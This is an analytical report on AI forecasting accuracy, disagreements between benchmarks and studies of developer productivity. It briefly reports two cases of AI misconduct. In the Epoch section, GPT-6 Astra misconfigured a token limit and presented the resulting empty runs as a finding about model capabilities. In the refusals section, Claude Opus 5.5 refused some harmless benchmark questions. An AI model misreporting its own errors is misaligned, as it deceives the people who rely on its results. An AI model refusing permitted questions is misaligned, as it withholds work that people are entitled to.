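Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts is much less favorable to forecasters than the AI 2025 results. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, which he joined in August 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports the experts' and public's median forecasts for FrontierMath, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the experts' median forecast for coding.

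| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% (experts), 50% (public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd), 14% (experts) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

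Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, and his forecast was still 62 points too low with three months to go. Only 23% of the experts had expected scores of 90% or more by 2030.

The forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of very hard programming problems, looks equally bad, but there is less evidence to judge it by. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard subset had 15 problems at the time, so each problem was worth almost 7 points. The experts' 14% meant solving about two problems. GPT-5.2 soon solved five, for a score of 33%, and Todd's figure of 53% would be eight. The forecast was clearly too low, since the experts didn't expect 33% until the end of 2030. But the same model could easily have solved two more or two fewer on a different set of 15 problems.

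According to Todd, forecasts by superforecasters and the public were the furthest below the outcomes. AI experts were closer but still too low, and company leaders were slightly too high. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that what company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months.

The largest errors were about mathematics. Todd gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class by the end of 2027. He now calls that estimate "woefully off", and a 7% forecast of an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict such progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

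### Why one survey did well and another badly

The two FrontierMath forecasts differ in three ways:

| | AI 2025 survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | From December 2024 | From August 2025 |
| Target date | End of 2025 | 2030 |
| Respondents | AI Digest's audience, mostly junior AI professionals | Prominent computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy |
| Median forecast | 40% | 75% |
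| Outcome | 40.7% | 94% by September 2026 |

A longer horizon leaves more room for error, but it can't be the main explanation. The LEAP experts forecast LiveCodeBench Pro results only about a year ahead, and models beat their forecast within weeks of the survey's close. Todd forecast 32% for FrontierMath about 16 months ahead. His figure was lower than the AI 2025 median, even though the median was for a date a year earlier and most AI 2025 respondents had answered at least seven months before him.

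The date of the survey mattered more. FrontierMath scores rose in bursts, and the AI 2025 respondents who answered after o3 had to predict a slow period. Scores rose from 24% to 40.7% in about a year, a gain of 0.78 in log-odds, and then to 94% in about nine months, a gain of 3.1. Someone who had predicted 2025 perfectly and assumed the same pace would continue would have forecast 60% for the end of 2026, more than 30 points too low. The good forecast for 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the same people would have predicted the 2026 rise.

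But even the slow pace of 2025 was faster than the LEAP experts expected. If scores had not moved between o3 and the LEAP survey, going from 24% to 75% by the end of 2030 would take a log-odds rise of about 0.4 a year, roughly half the pace of 2025. The experts' median was therefore already too low compared with the trend they could see.

The choice of respondents probably explains part of this, although their optimism about AI mattered less than one might expect. Within the AI 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later. LEAP's computer scientists, economists and policy researchers also gave similar forecasts. Familiarity with the tests is a likelier explanation. People who follow a newsletter about AI progress and choose to enter a contest on benchmark scores probably know the recent scores,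 while an eminent economist has little reason to.

### Earlier contests

Low forecasts for benchmarks go back to before ChatGPT. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted scores for June 2022. The two tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. Planned Obsolescence gives the results:

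| Test | Score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters had considered anything above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had expected even lower scores. A year later he forecast both tests again, and the results fell well within his distributions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Practice and recent surprises seem to have improved his forecasts.

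A bigger exercise followed from June to October 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast 172 questions, many about long-term dangers. By mid-2025, 38 of them had answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains. Four concerned AI tests: MATH, MMLU, the reading test QuALITY, and the date of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the probabilities that each group had given to the results that occurred:

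| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives an average Brier score of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the specialists. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. But faster progress in language models raised all four results, so each group's errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

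The forecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed much more expensive than either group predicted. General skepticism about rapid technical progress therefore doesn't explain the low AI forecasts.

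Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". Many questions involved slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which suits such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median showed no advantage over extending the trend. This supports starting a prediction of the next model's score from a trend line and departing from it only for good reasons.

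### The AI 2027 scenario and company leaders

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made enough dated predictions for its creators to measure how fast events were following it. At a pace of 50%, events take twice as long as in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the pace at about 65% in February 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, which means that a year of the scenario takes 13 to 17 months.

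The scenario's specific predictions vary widely in accuracy. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario's leading company had annualized revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion. The prediction that China would combine its AI projects and invest heavily in computing power in mid-2026 has not come true.

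The overall pace also depends on how the graders average. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The result for time horizons was either 104% or 66%, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and didn't match the forecasters' model. In August the graders dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the slow one for SWE-bench Verified, which may explain part of the apparent speed-up since February. They disclosed all of this, and every version of the overall pace has the scenario running somewhat ahead of events, but a forecaster would get very different dates from a 65% pace than from a 90% pace.

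Company leaders made bolder claims, and several failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five well-known forecasts with a settled result. It grades these four as missed:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
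- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

The one success was the forecast that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A hit rate of one in five looks much worse than Todd's "slightly too high", but the ledger is a deliberate selection of the loudest claims, so it can't show how reliable company leaders are in general. Its claims also count as failures if they hadn't come true by their dates, whereas Todd's rule allows three times as long, so some of those failures would count as merely early.

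A forecast's wording also affects how its accuracy is judged. Altman's forecast about agents counts as a miss, yet Lifland and Kokotajlo judged a similar passage in *AI 2027* "fairly accurate". *AI 2027* had said that coding systems would function more like employees in 2025, and they pointed to the rapid growth of Anthropic's Claude Code. Both verdicts are defensible because neither forecast included a number that would settle whether it came true.

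Forecasts often fail by being too early. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It found that the misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It graded that prediction a miss, but spending later passed that amount. The prediction was still a much better guide than the forecasts from the 2022 tournament, where both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million.

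### Whether the choice of questions creates the pattern

Todd chose which forecasts to review, and the ledger covers the boldest claims, so selection could explain the pattern in each. Questions fixed in advance are a fairer test. In the AI 2025 survey, four of the five benchmark medians were below the outcome, but two of those four were almost exact. If each median were independently as likely to be too low as too high, at least four of five would be too low about one time in five. The survey alone is therefore weak evidence that forecasters always underestimate AI. The 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament are stronger evidence, because their questions were also fixed in advance and the forecasts missed by a lot.

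Grading forecasts before their target date also overstates the share that were too low. The forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 was provably too low by September 2026, but it couldn't have been proved too high before 2030. Similarly, Todd thinks his own forecast that leading AI companies would reach a yearly revenue rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but in October he couldn't yet count it as a miss. This bias doesn't excuse the FrontierMath forecasts, which were wrong by a wide margin, but it weakens the claim that almost everyone was too low about almost everything.

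Forecasters may also prefer to ask about tasks that are easier for AI. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra checked ten predictions about what models could do by the end of the year. By mid-August she thought the milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. Models had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, but there was no sign of one organizing a 100-guest wedding. She noted that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Benchmarks have the same bias, so fast progress on them is weaker evidence of progress on work that is hard to define.

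The record supports the common view that forecasts of test scores are too low, but it gives less support to the view that forecasts of economic effects are too high. Forecasters repeatedly underestimated revenue, even those who expected rapid progress in AI, and most also underestimated how much of their work people would do with AI help. The forecasts that were too high were mainly about AI replacing workers or becoming a major public concern. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment in the broad economy by now, and they were right.

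## Why tests of the same models give different verdicts

GPT-6.2 Astra came first on two new benchmarks in November 2026. It scored 97.8% on questions that most people can answer in about a minute and 19.3% on specialist problems in fields such as chip design and law. Difficulty explains that gap, and nobody argues about it. The harder disagreements arise when testers form opposite opinions of the same model, or even of the same answers.

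### Right once or right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that look too easy for them. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with four questions that share the same logic but differ in details such as names or layout. In each family, at least three of four people had solved the original question with pen and paper. The researchers ran every model six times on every question, without tools.

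If c of n runs were right, the chance that k runs picked from them are all right is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. A more common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k runs is right:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs, its chance of being right on one try is 83%. Any four of those runs must include a right answer, so pass@4 is 100%, but the chance that all four are right (pass^4) is 33%. Kelly and colleagues score a family of four questions by multiplying their pass^4 values, which gives the chance of 16 right answers out of 16. If the model was right in every run on the other three questions, its family score is still 33%, although it was right in 23 of 24 runs.

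| Model | At least one of 16 right | One try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 100% | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 85.7% | 49.7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gets 100% or 49.7% for the same set of answers, depending on the measure. The five best models got 96 to 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. One-try scores were already close to the maximum when the benchmark came out, but the strictest measure still separates the models well. Opus 5.5, for example, trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 on sixteen.

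If Astra's errors fell at random across its runs, a 97.8% success rate would give 16 right answers in a row only 70% of the time. The measured figure is much higher because the errors cluster on a few questions. They hardly cluster by family. For the top twelve models, 61 to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of their four questions. In one family on spatial reasoning, the models failed 78 of 108 runs on a single version and only 11 of 324 on the other three. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs. Asking such a question again would help little, but rewording it often works.

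The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a panel of earlier models had failed, so a model that got 97% of them right could do even better on easy questions in general. Individual human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, and all four raters were right on 63% of them, even after the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest. Twelve of the 18 models did better than 90.8% on one try.

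People and models also find different things hard. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models did badly at counting objects, which people found easy. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Miscounting objects in a photograph is therefore poor evidence about a model's reasoning, although the same mistake by a person would be a reason to worry about their other work.

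### Parts of a job and whole jobs

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the Epoch Automation Reports, a collection of tasks from five areas of that work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The model has to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Graders then score its output using a rubric based on what they would look for in a colleague's work. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

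Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65%. If a person had submitted those outputs, Epoch would have rejected every one or sent it back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In November, Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard.

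A score of 65% doesn't mean that models are 65% of the way to doing the work. The items they satisfy may be the easier ones, and the last few can decide whether the output is usable. With a made-up rubric of ten items, and an equal and independent chance of success on each, the two ways of scoring diverge like this:

| Average rubric score | Share of outputs with all ten items right |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
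| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real successes are not independent, so the true figures would be less extreme. But the pattern helps explain why a benchmark researcher can see years of steady progress while a manager sees nothing worth delegating, and why the manager may then quickly change their mind.

Epoch's result also depends on which tasks remain in the collection. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping the tasks that models master, models will keep failing all the ones that remain. The collection is therefore good evidence about the remaining work, but not about how much work models have already taken over.

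In software, too, work can pass a test without being usable. In 2025, METR gave AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but couldn't be used as it stood, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. METR cautioned against relying on the exact numbers from such a small study, and the agents are now well over a year old. The point about scoring is less likely to become outdated, since an automatic test of whether code works doesn't measure whether other programmers can read it.

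### Checkable work and judgment

Reinforcement learning favours checkable work, so one might expect models to lag in work that calls for judgment. METR included some such work in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, citing MIT Technology Review, that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models did worse than people at scoring the philosophical arguments.

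The statement about the evaluations is second-hand and deserves caution. "Useful" is also a threshold, like Epoch's employee standard, so the designs could have improved a lot from one model to the next without any of them passing it.

METR's summary of its pre-release tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 is mixed, and a reader could accurately quote either half of it. METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on information from Anthropic and on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task about training a small language model quickly. But it also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic had the chance to edit the text, though METR approved the final version.

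Models don't always do best on tasks where software can check the answer. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures on its own agents, which had a 79% success rate at checking training runs but a 75% failure rate on complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Inference code is surely easier to test automatically than most research work. The coding tasks may be hard because the existing software is large or because a change can break many things.

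Todd (2026) accepts in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that models are worse at work that is hard to check, but argues that critics mistake worse performance for slower improvement. His first example of fast progress is LMCA, a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. He thinks models are only a couple of years behind on such tasks, but accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

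A two-year lag is still large, equal to 28 points at the usual pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. This is only an analogy, because the index doesn't measure judgment separately. Todd can therefore be right about the trend even if his opponents are right about what models do badly today. They disagree about whether the lag is stable. Epoch AI warned that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. In that case, the gap between the two kinds of work would widen even if models improved at both every year.

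### How the tasks decide the ranking

On 1 November, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law, quantitative trading and software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they chose the fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, and left out others such as government and real estate. They criticize two broader benchmarks, Agents' Last Exam and OpenAI's GDPval, for selecting fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's occupation database.

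Neither way of choosing is wrong. A benchmark built from a catalogue of occupations suits someone who wants to know how much of the economy's work a model could do. A buyer with an unusually hard engineering problem would learn more from GDPx. But a model's rank on one need not match its rank on the other, and the same holds for GDPx and Humanity's First Exam:

| Model | GDPx | Humanity's First Exam, all 16 right |
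|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% (1st) | 92.4% (1st) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 16.4% (2nd) | 73.7% (9th) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% (5th) | 80.5% (5th) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 10.1% (6th) | 85.8% (3rd) |

Kan and colleagues conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are "decisively" ahead of all other models and that Gemini 4 Neon is overrated. Their benchmark is rather small for such firm language. If each task is scored as pass or fail, a score of 16.4% on 206 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points. On that basis, Astra leads Fable 5.2 by six tasks, and Carbon leads Neon by fewer than two. The gap between Astra and Neon is harder to attribute to chance. Someone who mostly needs a model to read pictures reliably could still reasonably prefer Neon to Fable 5.2.

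The mix of tasks can also reverse a ranking within one benchmark. Gemini 4 Hydrogen beat GPT-6.1 Terra 93.3% to 86.6% on the mathematical and algorithmic families of Humanity's First Exam, although the error ranges overlap. It lost 47.9% to 71.4% on the vision families. Terra finished ahead overall, partly because 51 of the 136 families test vision and only 40 test mathematics and algorithms.

Rankings also depend on how tests treat refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the runs in Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because they think a model shouldn't refuse harmless questions, and this lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kan and colleagues publish a second GDPx leaderboard that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the fields where safety filters sometimes block a model. It also gives partial credit, while the main leaderboard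 marks legal and financial tasks as either right or wrong. They think one could defend either leaderboard as the correct one. That seems fair, since a blocked answer is useless to the customer but doesn't show what the model would have written.

The scaffold matters at least as much as the tasks, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. It also affects measurements of cost. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports that two testers, DataCamp and MindStudio, reached opposite conclusions about which model was cheaper, and attributes the conflict to differences in prompts, thinking effort, reuse of stored text and the coding scaffold.

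### When another model does the grading

Human graders are slow and expensive, so many testers have a language model judge the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines how reliable such scores can be. In simplified form:

reliability = V / (V + J / m + E / q)

- V is the variance that comes from real differences between the tested models.
- J is the variance that comes from judges favouring different models.
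- E is the remaining noise on each test item.
- m is the number of judges, and q is the number of items.

Adding items shrinks the last term but not J / m, so reliability has a ceiling. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers, the ceiling for one judge was 0.706, below the conventional minimum of 0.8. This means J is about 0.42 times V, so adding a second judge, which halves J / m, would raise the ceiling to about 0.83. On three of the four benchmarks in the study, two judges with 30 items gave more reliable scores than one judge could with any number of items.

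These ceilings depend on which judges the researchers include, and they apply to answers whose quality is partly a matter of opinion. Short factual answers are easier to grade consistently. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade Humanity's First Exam against reference answers, then had Claude Fable 5.2 audit the answers marked wrong. It flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible. The choice of grader therefore causes more disagreement about essays, designs and research plans, which are also the tasks where people most want to know how good models are.

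### Too generous or too harsh

Some critics say benchmarks make models look more useful than they are. Naam argues that mechanically scored tests favour well-defined tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show the difference between benchmark results and real work. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts had implied. Hong, Burnham and Bye add that testers often calibrate benchmarks to distinguish models from one another, without reference to what a person can do.

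Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join UC Berkeley, was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, he welcomed the more creative evaluations and said much more work is needed for a fuller understanding. His comment supports the critics on open-ended tasks but is narrower than Naam's claim that the main charts are wrong.

One objection to Naam's comparison, which he discusses in his post, is that some of the tasks people give an agent at work may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Given the slope of METR's curve for GPT-5, that alone would make the measured time horizon about a fifth as long. If 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. An employer might reply that impossible requests are part of real work,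 and that a good employee would say when a task can't be done.

Other observers think that tests and everyday impressions make models look weaker than they are. One reason is low effort settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5's strict score on Humanity's First Exam was 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at maximum effort. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with almost no thinking and 44.7% at high effort. People also judge by older models. Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher than Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier.

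People can easily keep citing test results after they are out of date. In November 2026, for example, a reader commenting on the post by Hong and colleagues compared Epoch's 65% with a test of 240 real freelance projects, in which the best agent had automated 2.5% of the work and GPT-5 had automated 1.7%. GPT-5 was then 15 months old and 16 index points behind GPT-6 Astra, so we can learn little from its result about the models that Epoch tested.

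Kan and colleagues offer a different explanation for poor impressions of the newest models. They think most people who praise or attack models on Twitter don't work on problems hard enough to reveal the differences between them, and that their opinions reflect how pleasant a model is to use. This is plausible, but the argument also serves Kan and colleagues' interests, because they made a very hard benchmark.

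Better elicitation has limits. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on vision. More thinking does little for a model that has misread an image. The use of old models can't explain Epoch's November result either, because Hong tested the two models at the top of the index.

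### What people mean by "can do"

The meaning of OpenAI's September announcement of an automated "research intern" depends on how it defines the term. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says its measurements show that it has reached this goal. Yet by its own November figures, which Udinmwen reports, its agents finished without human help only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Both statements can be true because the definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate. Readers who take "can carry out" to mean "usually succeeds alone" will think OpenAI has exaggerated.

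Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines his terms more explicitly. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes artificial general intelligence as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. This definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many, so Fable 5.2 could nearly meet it and still fail Epoch's employee standard.

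Mollick also makes a testable claim, that Fable 5.2's unevenness is no longer about simple errors. Kelly and colleagues found that the model gave a wrong answer or none on 6.6% of single tries at simple questions, and that it was right in all 16 runs on only 62.4% of the vision families. The questions were chosen to catch earlier models, but that is still too many failures to dismiss. Mollick's description probably fits the written and creative work he tried better than it fits reading pictures.

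Sorting disagreements in this way shows which of them more testing could resolve:

| Reason for disagreement | Mainly about | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One success or repeated success | Meaning | Stating how many failures the use can tolerate |
| Part of a job or the whole job | Meaning | Stating who checks and finishes the work |
| Refusals | Meaning | Publishing scores with and without them |
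| Checkable work or judgment | Facts | Repeating the same judgment tasks over several releases |
| Effort, scaffold and age of the model | Facts | Running the newest model under several setups |
| Grader | Facts | Having several graders score the same answers |
| Choice of tasks | Both | Publishing results by field, so that readers can apply their own weights |

Some claims already include useful details about the test conditions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Without the times, a reader would see the seven-point gain but not that Astra took only about half as long.

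Two capability claims are comparable only if each includes at least the following. The examples describe Claude Sonnet 5.5's score of 67.6% on Humanity's First Exam.

- **Model:** the exact version, here Claude Sonnet 5.5.
- **Date:** when the test took place or the results came out, here November 2026.
- **Effort setting:** here max.
- **Tools:** the scaffold and anything the model could use, here none.
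- **Attempts:** how many the model had and how many had to succeed, here 16 out of 16 across four related questions.
- **Grader:** who or what judged the answers, here Gemini 3.1 Pro with a reference answer.

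## What programmers report and what studies of their work find

Software developers are among the heaviest users of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI daily. Some report very large time savings, and MIT Sloan quotes an economist who hears of programmers doing a day's work in minutes. Such claims compare the time a job took with the time it would have taken without AI, which the programmer can only estimate.

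### METR's trial of early 2025

METR ran the best-known test of such claims, a randomized trial with 16 open-source developers, between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code each.

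Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers described the tasks before the draw, they could not tailor the descriptions to the result. Developers could use AI on 136 of the 246 tasks. On those, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

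The trial measured this quantity:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers used the developers' forecasts to correct for difficulty. The correction reduced the measured slowdown from 34% to 19%.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
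| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The slowdown is not very certain, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. But even the 2% end is 22 points away from what the developers believed. METR (2025) therefore considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

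The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. They may have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier, though the researchers found no clear evidence either way.

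Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable output (developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions) and unwritten knowledge that the models lacked. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, which weakens the common objection that the developers were beginners with the tools.

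The trial therefore tested AI where the human had an unusually large advantage. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI greatly speeding up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. The models were also weak by later standards. METR puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at about an hour, and the trial's tasks took people who knew the code well two hours on average, so most were probably too long for the model to finish alone.

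### Repeating the trial once developers relied on AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It had 57 participants, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
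| 47 new ones | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include the possibility of a slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

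Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI. The other two, like those the participant avoided, each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving is zero. METR thinks the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing tasks are those where AI helps most.

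METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people who disliked working without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

The first trial had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The participant could believe that AI had been a hindrance a few months earlier, but found this much harder to believe of the newer models. METR (2026) similarly concluded in a progress report that more recent models speed developers up. That is probably right, but the second trial can't establish by how much.

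### Time savings in 5,305 transcripts

METR (2026) also tried a method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. It used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

GPT-5 estimated from a condensed version of each transcript how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful part of the work. METR divided this estimate by the person's time, measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person had typed at least one message. The resulting factor ranged from about 1.5 for one employee to 13 for another. The employee with the highest factor ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

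METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones, but were more often too high than too low. When several employees estimated their own savings for a few days, all their estimates were below METR's figure. The transcripts also contain only work that people chose to give to AI, including some they would otherwise have skipped. In one small sample, this extra work made up about 47% of the estimated time. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its estimate of the engineering effort behind Codex's output, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

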